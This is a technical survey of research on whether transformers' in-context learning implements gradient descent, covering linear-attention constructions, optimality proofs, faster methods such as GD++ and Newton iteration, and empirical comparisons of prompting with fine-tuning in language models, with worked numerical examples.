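$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \|W x_i - y_i\|^2$$

One step of gradient descent from a starting value $W_0$, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the weights by

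$$\Delta W = -\eta\, \nabla L(W_0) = -\frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (W_0 x_i - y_i)\, x_i^\top$$

The prediction for a query $x$ after this step is

$$(W_0 + \Delta W)\,x = W_0 x + \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - W_0 x_i)\,(x_i^\top x)$$

Each demonstration contributes its error under the starting model, multiplied by the dot product of its input and the query. Attention computes sums of the same form, with values in place of the errors and key-query scores in place of the dot products.

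To make the match exact, von Oswald and colleagues drop the softmax, which leaves linear self-attention. They also put a whole demonstration into a single token, $e_i = (x_i, y_i)$. A layer then updates token $j$ by

$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P \sum_{i=1}^{N} (W_V e_i)\,(W_K e_i)^\top (W_Q e_j)$$

where $P$ is a projection matrix applied to the result. They choose

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ W_0 & -I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N} I$$

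The layer's output follows in four steps:

1. The key and query matrices keep $x$ and delete $y$, so the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is $x_i^\top x_j$.
2. The value matrix turns demonstration $i$ into $(0,\ W_0 x_i - y_i)$, which is the starting model's error on it.
3. Adding up errors times scores and multiplying by $\eta/N$ gives $(0,\ -\Delta W x_j)$.
4. The input part of each token therefore stays the same, and the label part changes from $y_j$ to $y_j - \Delta W x_j$.

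The layer subtracts from each label the change that the gradient step makes to the model's prediction for that example. The query's token starts as $(x, -W_0 x)$ and ends as $(x, -(W_0 + \Delta W)x)$, so reversing the sign of its last entry gives the updated model's prediction. No token contains $\Delta W$ itself. A second layer with the same matrices carries out the next gradient step on the new labels.

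Dherin and colleagues derive the same one-step equivalence from their implicit weight updates, in a simplified setting, and call it an existence proof.

### The construction with numbers

Take two demonstrations, $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 3)$, the model $y = wx$ and the query $x = 3$. Starting at $w = 0$, the errors are $-2$ and $-3$, so the gradient is

$$\tfrac12\big[(-2)(1) + (-3)(2)\big] = -4$$

A step with rate 0.3 gives $w = 1.2$ and the prediction $1.2 \times 3 = 3.6$. In the attention layer, the scores between the query and the two demonstrations are $1 \times 3 = 3$ and $2 \times 3 = 6$, and with the signs reversed the sum is

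$$\tfrac{0.3}{2}\,(2 \times 3 + 3 \times 6) = 0.15 \times 24 = 3.6$$

The labels are now $2 - 1.2 = 0.8$ and $3 - 2.4 = 0.6$. A second layer adds $0.15 \times (0.8 \times 3 + 0.6 \times 6) = 0.9$, which brings the prediction to 4.5, the same as a second gradient step.

Ordinary softmax attention could not produce 3.6 by averaging the labels, because no weighted average of 2 and 3 can be larger than 3. The softmax of the scores 3 and 6 gives the two demonstrations weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, so the average is about 2.95. Some other matrix would have to rescale this result to reach 3.6.

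With more layers, the predictions approach the least-squares answer. The slope that fits the two points best is $w = \sum x_i y_i / \sum x_i^2 = 8/5 = 1.6$, and the prediction is 4.8. A Bayesian gives a different answer. Suppose the prior for $w$ is normal with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$, and the labels contain normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The posterior mean is then

$$\hat w = \frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sum x_i^2 + \lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

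This is ridge regression, which shrinks the least-squares answer towards zero. If both variances are 1, $\hat w = 8/6 = 1.33$ and the prediction is 4.0.

| Method | $w$ | Prediction at $x = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, rate 0.3 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Two gradient steps | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Least squares | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Bayesian posterior mean | 1.33 | 4.0 |

A single step would match the posterior mean here if the rate were $N/(\sum x_i^2 + 1) = 2/6 = 1/3$. But this rate depends on the inputs, and would have to be $1/7$ if they were 2 and 3 instead of 1 and 2. A trained layer has one fixed rate in its weights, so it can't match the Bayesian prediction on every prompt. With several input variables, even a rate chosen for each prompt is generally not enough, because the posterior mean shrinks different directions by different amounts.

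### What training finds

To test whether training produces these weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on prompts that each contained ten examples of a linear function of ten variables. They compared the trained layer with one step of gradient descent starting from zero weights, using the learning rate that worked best on average over 10,000 tasks.

The trained layer and the constructed one had the same loss, made almost the same predictions, and responded almost identically to small changes in the query. Their weights also matched after a correction for scale, which is necessary because doubling one matrix product and halving the other leaves the output unchanged. Averaging the two sets of weights gave a layer that worked just as well. This is stronger evidence than matching outputs that the two layers use the same algorithm, since averaging the weights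 of layers that use different algorithms would not usually give a layer that works.

Both methods' errors also rose together on inputs from a wider range than in training, because a learning rate tuned to small inputs overshoots on large ones. This may partly explain why Garg and colleagues' network did so badly on inputs three times as large, though networks can fail on unfamiliar data for many other reasons.

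The match with gradient descent is looser in networks that are more like ordinary transformers. Adding softmax attention and layer normalisation (a rescaling of the vectors at each layer) weakened the resemblance but did not remove it. Putting inputs and labels in separate tokens, as in real text, also made the task harder. A two-layer network then took about ten times as long to train and matched one gradient step rather than two. It seemed to use its first layer to copy each label into the token of its input, which left only the second layer for the gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues could not get this to work with a linear first layer, so they used softmax there.

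The construction also extends to curved functions. If an MLP first transforms each input into features $m(x)$, the attention layer can take a gradient step on a linear model of those features. When von Oswald and colleagues tested this on sine waves, the trained transformer's predictions were very similar to those of an MLP whose last layer received one gradient step.

Akyürek and colleagues investigated the same hypothesis at about the same time, in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (2022). Their construction uses several layers, including MLPs, to carry out one step of gradient descent with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they showed that transformers trained on linear regression can emulate both gradient descent and ridge regression. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that training won't necessarily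 find the weights in this more elaborate construction.

### Why one step is the best that one linear layer can do

Experiments can't rule out that a different setting of the weights would have done better. Two theoretical papers ruled this out for a single layer of linear attention. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* that a layer that takes one gradient step achieves the lowest possible training loss. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) proved a similar result for data with noisy labels in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*.

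The proof by Mahankali and colleagues starts by rewriting the loss. If $w_{\text{layer}}$ is the weight vector that the layer effectively uses after processing the prompt, and $\hat w$ is the ridge regression solution, then

$$\text{loss} = C + \mathbb{E}\,\|w_{\text{layer}} - \hat w\|^2$$

where $C$ does not depend on the layer. This is the split between posterior variance and Bayes gap again. Training pulls the layer towards the Bayesian answer, but the layer can't get all the way there. With the $N$ inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$, ridge regression needs the inverse matrix $(X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}$, and one linear attention layer can only multiply and add. One gradient step is the closest it can come.

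The theorem also gives the best learning rate. For $n$ examples with $d$ independent standard normal inputs, it works out in the notation above as

$$\eta = \frac{n}{n + d + 1 + \sigma^2}$$

The rate is 0.48 with ten noiseless examples and ten variables, and 0.99 with 1,000 examples. When the examples are few or noisy, a smaller step keeps the layer from fitting chance features of the sample. For two examples of one variable with unit noise, the formula gives 0.4. At that rate, the layer predicts 4.8 on the prompt with inputs 1 and 2, instead of the Bayesian 4.0, because those inputs are larger than average and the fixed rate does not adjust to them.

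One step of gradient descent is still inaccurate. With $d = 20$ and no noise, the best single step has an error of $(d+1)/(n+d+1)$, scaled so that always predicting zero has an error of 1. The error is 0.51 after 20 examples and 0.34 after 40. The 12-layer transformer of Garg and colleagues had errors of 0.02 and 0.0006 on the same distribution, so it must have been doing much more than one step.

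If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the optimal layer uses preconditioned gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix to take longer steps where the inputs vary less. Let the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$ in direction $i$. Ahn and colleagues show that, without noise, the best step size in that direction is

$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

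With ten examples and two directions whose variances are 1 and 0.1, the step sizes are 0.83 and 4.5. As $n$ grows, they approach 1 and 10, the inverses of the variances. The second term in the denominator makes the steps smaller when there are few examples. These values all depend on the training distribution and do not adjust to individual prompts.

The distribution of the labels has less effect. Mahankali and colleagues showed that when a randomly chosen neural network generates the labels, the best linear layer still takes one gradient step on a linear regression, because it can't represent anything more suitable.

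Optimal weights are useful only if training finds them. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) proves that gradient descent with very small steps finds them from a particular kind of starting weights, and leaves other starting weights to future work. Much less is known about deeper networks. Ahn and colleagues proved that the optimal weights for two layers, when the weights are restricted, carry out two gradient steps with separately tuned step sizes. For more layers, they found that multi-step methods occur at critical points, where the gradient of the training loss is zero. A critical point need not be the minimum, but their trained three-layer network reached a loss close to zero with weights of the predicted form.

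Softmax attention approximates linear attention when prompts are long. With many normally distributed inputs, the exponential weights shift the average in the direction of the query, and *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) shows that the output of a single softmax head then becomes proportional to the prediction of one gradient step. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) finds that a single layer of linear attention trained on infinitely long prompts can be Bayes-optimal, meaning that it reaches the lowest possible error. This is consistent with the theorem about the inverse matrix. The inputs have the same covariance in every infinitely long prompt, so the layer can store the inverse in its weights instead of computing it from the prompt.

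### Faster methods than plain gradient descent

When von Oswald and colleagues trained networks with two or five linear layers, these did better than two or five steps of gradient descent. A modified method, GD++, described them much more accurately. Before each step, it also transforms the inputs:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma X^\top X)\, x_j$$

Because $\gamma$ is small and positive, the transformation shrinks the inputs mainly along the directions in which they vary most. Plain gradient descent is slow when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others, since a step short enough for the steep directions makes little progress in the flat ones. If the steepness is 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, the transformation with $\gamma = 0.5$ changes these to 0.25 and 0.09. The ratio drops from 10 to less than 3, so a single learning rate works better for both directions.

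For a network that applies one layer twice, the trained weights again matched the constructed ones. For the five-layer network, GD++ matched the predictions only when each layer had its own learning rate and $\gamma$, which makes ten adjustable numbers, and averaging the weights with the simple scale correction raised the loss. The evidence that deeper networks carry out GD++ is therefore mostly that the predictions match. Ahn and colleagues give the claim some theoretical support, since a generalised version of GD++ appears at one of the critical points they analyse.

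GD++ takes some account of curvature, as second-order methods do. Newton's method goes further by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the curvature matrix, which for squared loss reaches the minimum in one step. A network can build up this inverse over several layers by repeating $M \leftarrow 2M - MAM$, where $A$ is the matrix to invert. For the ridge problem with inputs 1 and 2, $A$ is the number 6. Starting from $M = 0.1$, the iteration gives 0.14, 0.162 and 0.1665, while the exact inverse is 0.1667. Each step squares the relative error, which falls from 40% to 16%, 2.6% and 0.07%, whereas gradient descent multiplies the error by a constant factor. How a network's error falls from layer to layer can therefore help distinguish the two methods. Mahankali and colleagues cite a construction of Newton's algorithm in a transformer, and Fu and colleagues argue in *Transformers Learn Higher-Order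 Optimization Methods for In-Context Learning* (2023) that transformers trained on linear problems learn methods of this kind.

Networks can also converge faster than plain gradient descent while using only gradients. *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026) studies a single linear attention layer that uses chain of thought (CoT). The layer outputs an estimate of the weights, appends it to the prompt and processes the extended prompt again, with each pass corresponding to one iteration of an optimisation algorithm. Through training, the layer learns the heavy-ball method, which adds part of the previous step to the current one so that movement in a consistent direction builds up.

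Together, these results favour a broad version of the hypothesis. Trained networks seem to improve an estimate layer by layer, but plain gradient descent describes only the shallowest networks well.

### When the starting guess is wrong

Most of these results assume that the weights of the target functions average to zero, so gradient descent from $w = 0$ starts at the prior mean. Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) examined the case of a nonzero mean in *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent*. The initialisation in the title is the starting guess for the query's answer, not the random weights with which training begins.

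If the prior mean is $w = 1$ in the example with two demonstrations, gradient descent should start there. Both errors are then $-1$. The starting prediction for the query is $1 \times 3 = 3$, and the step adds $0.15 \times (3 + 6) = 1.35$, so the new prediction is 4.35. The usual set-up puts a zero in the query's label slot, so the layer has no starting prediction of 3 to add to.

In the experiments, this left a gap between linear attention and one gradient step from the right starting point. Adding attention heads helped only up to $d + 1$ heads and did not close the gap. It closed when Xie, Yuan and colleagues gave the layer an extra trainable vector, which it uses to compute a first guess for each query. The equivalence with gradient descent therefore still holds when the prior is not centred on zero, but only if the architecture supplies the starting point.

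Xie, Yuan and colleagues also added an initial guess to the prompts of two language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, on a task of rating how similar two sentences are. They report that this consistently lowered the squared error. The result is weak evidence that the models perform gradient descent, since a reasonable guess would help almost any method.

### Classification and softmax attention

The softmax is an obstacle in regression, but it fits naturally into classification. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, consider labels of $+1$ or $-1$ and a linear classifier with weights $w$. With $z_i = y_i x_i$, the product $w^\top z_i$ is positive if the classifier gets example $i$ right, and larger the further the example lies from the boundary. They use the exponential loss, a close relative of the logistic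 loss:

$$L(w) = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n e^{-w^\top z_i}$$

Dividing the gradient by the loss gives

$$-\frac{\nabla L(w)}{L(w)} = \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{e^{-w^\top z_i}}{\sum_j e^{-w^\top z_j}}\; z_i$$

The fractions are a softmax over the scores $-w^\top z_i$, so one softmax attention head can carry out a step of this normalised gradient descent exactly, and $L$ layers can carry out $L$ steps.

With one variable and two examples, $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 2$, the softmax weights are equal at $w = 0$. A step of size 1 gives $w = 1.5$ and changes the softmax weights to 0.82 for the first example and 0.18 for the second, so attention moves towards the example nearer the boundary. As the number of layers grows, the classifier's direction approaches the maximum-margin solution, the boundary farthest from the nearest examples on either side.

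Zhang and Cao then trained one layer to imitate a single step of plain gradient descent, but proved that it learns the normalised version instead. The loss is nearly the same across the training prompts, so dividing by it only rescales the step, which makes the two versions hard to tell apart. They differ when the layer is applied repeatedly, because plain gradient descent slows down as the loss falls, while the normalised steps stay large. Repeated application of the trained layer also works on inputs from distributions not used in training, provided they have a single peak of a suitable shape.

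The architecture determined which algorithm the network learned, as it did with the linear layer that treats every problem as linear regression. Knowing the training data, or even the algorithm the network was trained to imitate, would not have been enough to predict which algorithm it learned.

### How the two accounts fit together

"Bayesian" names the prediction that minimises the expected error, and "gradient descent" names one way to compute a prediction. The two accounts can therefore both be true of the same network. In the regression example the Bayesian answer is 4.0, and quite different procedures arrive at it:

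- Gradient descent on the squared error plus a penalty of $w^2$, with the same averaging and the same rate of 0.3, predicts 3.6, then 3.96, then 3.996.
- Updating the posterior after each demonstration gives 3.0 after the first and 4.0 after the second. For several variables, the Sherman–Morrison formula does this without inverting a matrix from scratch, and Akyürek and colleagues showed that a transformer can represent it.
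- Newton's method reaches 4.0 in one step.

A network that outputs 4.0 could be using any of these methods, so a match with Bayes' rule is no evidence against gradient descent. A network with too few layers for the exact answer may still be approximating the Bayesian prediction by gradient descent, which Mahankali and colleagues make explicit by rewriting the loss. They also report that Akyürek and colleagues' networks learned ridge regression when they had enough capacity, whereas one linear layer trained towards the same target learned a single gradient step.

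In the algorithmic account, the starting guess corresponds to the prior mean, and the penalty corresponds to the ratio of noise to prior variance. The preconditioner stores what the network has learned about the inputs, and it can also store which functions are likely. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* gives an example with quadratic functions of five variables, which have 21 coefficients. One transformer was trained only on functions from a hidden two-dimensional family. With four examples in the prompt, its error was 0.078, compared with 0.677 for ridge regression on all 21 coefficients, and ridge regression needed 20 examples to catch up. Gradient descent could need as few examples as the transformer if its preconditioner allowed movement only within those two dimensions. But most of the learning would then have happened in pretraining, which raises the question of whether demonstrations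 teach the model a new task or only identify one it has already learned.

The two accounts sometimes make different predictions, however. In Zhang and Cao's setting, the true classifier is equally likely to point in any direction and the labels contain no errors. The Bayesian prediction for a new point is then a majority vote among all classifiers that fit the demonstrations. The maximum-margin solution is only one of those classifiers, so its prediction can differ from the majority's. On points where it does, adding layers brings the network closer to the maximum-margin prediction but no closer to the Bayesian one.

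## Do pretrained language models perform gradient descent on their prompts?

Small networks trained on regression problems can learn to take gradient steps in their forward pass. A post on the Alignment Forum, *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, objects that this work concerns toy tasks and usually one-layer models, not language models like GPT. Other researchers make a stronger claim about language models themselves, arguing that processing demonstrations has much the same effect as fine-tuning the model's weights on them.

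### Attention rewritten as a weight update

The claim comes from Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* Their argument starts from the match between attention without the softmax and gradient descent on a linear layer. Each training input $x_i$ adds a matrix $e_i x_i^\top$ to the layer's weights, where $e_i$ is an error signal, and in the match $x_i$ corresponds to a key and $e_i$ to a value. Dai and colleagues then run this argument in reverse. Write $k_i, v_i$ for the keys and values of the demonstration tokens, and $k'_j, v'_j$ for those of the tokens in the query's own text. Without the softmax, an attention head outputs

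$$\sum_j v'_j\,({k'_j}^\top q) + \sum_i v_i\,(k_i^\top q) = (W_{\text{zero}} + \Delta W_{\text{ICL}})\,q, \qquad \Delta W_{\text{ICL}} = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$$

where $W_{\text{zero}} = \sum_j v'_j {k'_j}^\top$ is the matrix that the head would apply in a prompt without demonstrations. The demonstrations add $\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}$ to it. Dai and colleagues call the values $v_i$ "meta-gradients" and describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

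The algebra is correct for attention without the softmax, but it contains no loss. In a layer that gradient descent trains, $e_i$ depends on how wrong the layer's output was. In an attention head, $v_i$ is the token's vector multiplied by the value matrix, whatever that matrix is. Von Oswald and colleagues had to choose a particular value matrix to make $v_i$ an error. Without such a choice, $\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}$ is a weight update only in that it is a matrix added to another matrix. Experiments are needed to test whether it resembles the update from real fine-tuning.

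### The evidence from similarity measures

Dai and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning in two GPT-style models with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. They used six classification datasets, mostly about sentiment, and up to 32 demonstrations. To keep fine-tuning close to prompting, they trained only the matrices that produce keys and values, took one step per demonstration, and kept the demonstrations in the same order and text format.

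| Measure | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the errors corrected by fine-tuning that prompting also corrected | 85.6% | 89.4% | None given |
| Similarity of the changes to attention outputs | 0.186 | 0.225 | About 0 for random changes |
| Similarity of attention scores within the query's text | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to the demonstrations' tokens | 0.193 | 0.214 | About 0 for random scores |

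The two similarity rows use the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

The high share of corrected errors may reflect prompting's overall accuracy, which averaged 75.5% for the smaller model. At that accuracy, prompting would match about three quarters of fine-tuning's corrections even if its correct answers were spread at random over the questions. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, prompting matched 91.8% of fine-tuning's corrections and answered 92.7% of all questions correctly. Prompting also had a larger effect than fine-tuning on the same examples, which raised average accuracy from 55% with no examples to only 64%.

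Dai and colleagues also applied momentum, a technique from optimisation, to attention. They added a decaying sum of earlier value vectors to attention's output and trained a 350-million-parameter model with this change. The model averaged 54.7% accuracy on six in-context learning tasks, compared with 51.9% for an ordinary transformer. Dai and colleagues count this as support for their theory, but they also note that the change gives recent tokens more weight in attention, which other work had already found helpful in language models. The gain may therefore have nothing to do with gradient descent.

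### Networks that cannot learn score just as well

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) identifies a flaw in the measure for attention outputs. Dai and colleagues had scaled every output vector to the same length before computing how much it changed, which can make unrelated changes look similar.

Let $z$ be the output vector without demonstrations, with length 1. Suppose prompting adds a random vector $r$ and fine-tuning adds another, $r'$, both of length $\sqrt3$ and at right angles to $z$ and to each other. The new vectors $z + r$ and $z + r'$ then have length 2. After scaling, the changes are

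$$\frac{z+r}{2} - z = \frac{r - z}{2}, \qquad \frac{z+r'}{2} - z = \frac{r' - z}{2}$$

Both contain $-z$, so their cosine similarity is 1/4, although $r$ and $r'$ have nothing in common. This is more than either average in the table. Smaller changes produce a smaller artefact, but it still mattered in practice, as the similarity for the 1.3-billion-parameter model fell from 0.187 to 0.102 without the scaling.

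Deutch and colleagues then repeated the comparison on a network with random weights, which cannot learn in context. On the five datasets in this comparison, the similarity of changes to attention outputs averaged 0.09 for both the pretrained and the untrained network. A network with trained embeddings and normalisation layers but otherwise random weights scored 0.12. The measure therefore doesn't detect anything the model acquired in pretraining.

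The evidence from attention scores is less one-sided. Dai and colleagues had compared the scores themselves, which were already fairly similar before fine-tuning. Deutch and colleagues compared the changes in the scores instead. The pretrained network averaged 0.22 on this measure and the untrained one 0.15, although the untrained network was slightly higher on two of the five datasets.

### Information from later layers

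Deutch and colleagues also point out a structural difference between in-context learning and fine-tuning, which they call layer causality. When a model processes a prompt, the output of its fifth layer depends only on the first five layers. In fine-tuning, gradients pass backwards from the loss at the end of the network, so the update to the fifth layer depends on every layer above it. Information from those later layers is not available when a forward pass reaches the fifth layer. A transformer can be built to simulate the backward pass of a smaller transformer inside its own forward pass, but Deutch and colleagues know of no sign that real models do this.

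Deutch and colleagues tested a kind of fine-tuning without this problem. It uses the model's final matrix to turn each layer's output directly into a next-token prediction, then updates only that layer to improve the prediction. Averaged over six datasets, this raised the similarity to prompting from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention scores. These values are still low, since a cosine of 0.167 corresponds to an angle of about 80 degrees. The method also produces much larger gradients, and the researchers could not rule out that the larger gradients caused the improvement.

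### From some weights to the weights that training finds

With certain weights, a transformer performs gradient descent, but Shen and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that training on text produces such weights. For example, most of the regression experiments trained transformers only on sequences of input-output pairs from the same family of tasks as the test, and text contains few such sequences.

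They also compared von Oswald and colleagues' construction with the weights of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta. The construction's key and query matrices copy the input half of each token's vector and delete the label half. If each half has 4,096 entries, the length of a token vector in LLaMA-7B, each matrix has $8{,}192^2$ entries, or about 67 million. Only 4,096 of them are nonzero, so more than 99.99% are zero. LLaMA's matrices have far fewer entries close to zero.

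This rules out the construction as written, but not every equivalent version of it. The number of zeros depends on the coordinates the network uses for its vectors. Rotating all the vectors, and the matrices to match, would replace the zeros with other numbers without changing what the layer computes. A better test would use a property that rotation doesn't change, such as the rank of the matrix.

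Shen and colleagues also object that the construction stores the factor $\eta/N$, the learning rate divided by the number of demonstrations, in fixed weights. A language model has to handle any number of demonstrations, and they see no explanation of how it would arrive at the right factor. They also examined checkpoints of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, between 310,000 and 380,000 training steps. Its weights kept changing while its in-context accuracy stayed about the same, so a proof about one setting of the weights is not enough, although many different settings could all carry out gradient descent.

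### Order effects and output distributions

Gradient descent on the average loss ignores the order of the examples, so prompting can match it exactly only if prompting also ignores the order. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight demonstrations from AGNews, a news classification dataset, in ten different orders. The output probabilities varied much more between orders with prompting than with fine-tuning. The same was true of GPT-J and Qwen-7B.

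Deutch and colleagues reply that this objection disappears if gradient descent uses one example at a time, as it did in Dai and colleagues' experiments. Shen and colleagues had already tested stochastic gradient descent and Adam, updating on a few examples at a time, and found that prompting was more sensitive to order than either. But they took their first measurement after 20 passes through the examples, and the effect of order shrinks as training continues. Dai and colleagues made only one pass, when order should matter most, so this comparison does not show whether the objection applies to their experiments.

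Shen and colleagues also compared the outputs of the two methods on four datasets: AGNews, SST-2, and two tests of whether one text implies another, CB and RTE. They prompted LLaMA-7B with one, two, four or eight demonstrations, or fine-tuned it on the same examples for 200 passes at four learning rates. Three measures compared the results:

- Accuracy, counting an answer as correct only if it was the most probable token in the whole vocabulary.
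- Token overlap, the share of the ten most probable tokens that two output distributions have in common.
- Overlap cosine similarity, which also compares the probabilities of the shared tokens.

Prompting and fine-tuning differed clearly on all three. Two prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders gave much more similar distributions than a prompt and a fine-tuned model did. In most settings prompting was also more accurate, and it improved faster with more demonstrations. Fine-tuning needed 512 examples to reach accuracy comparable to that of prompting with a few:

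| Dataset | Fine-tuned on 8 examples | Fine-tuned on 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 42% | 69% |
| CB | 39% | 72% |
| SST-2 | 49% | 75% |
| RTE | 36% | 65% |

Accuracy on RTE can fall below 50%, although there are only two answers, because any other word counts as an error.

With a single demonstration, a different version of fine-tuning nearly matched prompting on each dataset. The gap between fine-tuning and prompting was about the same size in models from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. Gaps were similar when only the value matrix of one middle or late layer was updated, where the regression results suggest an internal model might be.

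The low overlap doesn't show that prompts work by some principle other than gradient descent. When Shen and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with each other, at different learning rates and stages of training, most pairs also had little overlap, so two models can differ this much even when gradient descent produced both. The result does mean that prompting is not interchangeable with fine-tuning as people ordinarily do it. Shen and colleagues call the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent an open hypothesis.

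### Which versions of the claim survive

Prompting a language model isn't exactly equivalent to gradient descent on the average loss over its demonstrations, because the order of the demonstrations affects the model's output but not the average loss. Prompting may still loosely resemble one pass of fine-tuning on the model's own weights, but this claim has lost most of its support. The main similarity measure gives the same result for a network that can't learn in context, and ordinary fine-tuning uses information that a forward pass lacks.

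The claim about regression networks is different, and Deutch and colleagues complain that using the same name for both claims obscures this. In regression networks, gradient descent updates only a small internal model, and no later layer has to send anything back to an earlier one, so the proofs and experiments on small transformers still hold. It is unknown whether language models run such a small internal model, because the experiments on LLaMA instead changed the model's own value matrices to reduce its error on text.

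### The context as a change to the MLP

Dherin and colleagues instead keep the attention layer unchanged and ask how the MLP after it would have to change to make up for a missing context. Their approach requires neither linear attention nor a particular kind of prompt.

Let $a_0$ be the attention output at the query token when the context is empty, and $a_n$ the output when the context has $n$ tokens. The MLP begins by multiplying this vector by a matrix $W$. Its output will be the same in both cases if some matrix $M$ satisfies

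$$(W + M)\,a_0 = W a_n, \qquad \text{or} \qquad M a_0 = W(a_n - a_0)$$

Many matrices do. Each row of $M$ only needs to have the right dot product with $a_0$, and the shortest such row is parallel to $a_0$. The smallest solution, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is therefore

$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_n - a_0)\,a_0^\top}{\|a_0\|^2}$$

Multiplying by $a_0$ confirms this, since $a_0^\top a_0 = \|a_0\|^2$ cancels the denominator. The matrix is a column times a row, so it has rank one. The only condition is that $a_0$ is not zero.

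Real transformer blocks also have a skip connection, which adds the MLP's input to its output. Removing the context changes that input too, so a second correction adds $a_n - a_0$ to the MLP's output bias. Applying both corrections layer by layer reproduces the output of the whole network. In a ten-layer transformer trained on regression, the outputs agreed to about one part in a million.

Dherin and colleagues point out that such a change exists for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network, so the theorem can't by itself explain why pretrained models learn from demonstrations and untrained ones don't.

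### Why each query needs its own patch

The formula contains $a_0$ and $a_n$, which both depend on the query token. A small example shows how much this matters. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad a_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad a_n = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The context changes the attention output by $(0, 1)$, and $W$ turns this into $(1, 2)$. The patch and the new weights are

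$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W + \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The new weights send $a_0$ to $(2, 2)$, which equals $W a_n$. Now suppose a second query has $a_0 = (0, 1)$, which the same context also changes to $(1, 1)$. The MLP should again receive $(2, 2)$, but the patched weights give $(1, 2)$, as the original weights do. The patch doesn't change the output for any vector at right angles to the first $a_0$, so the second query needs a different patch.

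Fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all queries, whereas this construction produces a new set for each query and each generated token. Computing the patch also requires $a_n$, so the model has to process the context before the patch can replace it.

If attention is linear, part of the update can be the same for every query. The change in the attention output is then $\sum_i v_i k_i^\top q$, which contains the matrix $\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}$ that Dai and colleagues found. Only $q$ and $a_0$ differ between queries. With softmax attention, each demonstration's weight depends on the whole prompt and the query, so the update can't be separated from the query in this way.

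### Extensions to modern architectures

In December 2025, *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* extended the result to every token position, every block and a more accurate version of the standard block, which normalises vectors before the attention layer and again before the MLP. If $f$ is the full input to the MLP without the context and $g_i$ is its input at position $i$ with the context, the update is

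$$\Delta W_i = \frac{W(g_i - f)\,f^\top}{\|f\|^2}$$

Each position again needs its own update. The paper confirmed the formula on five-layer transformers trained on regression with two input variables, but did not test language models. For a given prompt, the pattern of similarities between the updates for different positions was similar from block to block, but the updates for the last position showed no consistent relation across blocks.

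Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) tested the algebra on Google's Gemma 3 in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*. Gemma models have no output bias to absorb the second correction, so the researchers changed a scaling vector instead. They asked the model for a weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. With patched weights and no prompt, it produced almost exactly the same probabilities as the original model with the prompt. They recomputed the patch for every generated token, each time absorbing the prompt and all the text so far. This confirms that the algebra works in a real language model, but not that the model learns by changing its weights.

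They also note that infinitely many updates give the same output. In theory, changing only the last layer would be enough. They chose rank-one patches spread over all the layers because these are small and easier to interpret, so the patches depend partly on that choice and not only on how the model works.

### Any sequence of updates can look like gradient descent

Dherin and colleagues also follow the patch as the context grows by one token at a time. If $W_i$ is the patched matrix after $i$ tokens, then

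$$W_{i+1} - W_i = \frac{W(a_{i+1} - a_i)\,a_0^\top}{\|a_0\|^2}$$

They write this as a step of gradient descent, $W_{i+1} = W_i - h\,\nabla L_i(W_i)$, with learning rate $h = 1/\|a_0\|^2$ and a separate loss $L_i$ for each token. But they acknowledge that *any* series of additive updates can be written this way. For any update $G_i$, the loss $L_i(W) = -\mathrm{trace}(G_i^\top W)/h$ produces that update.

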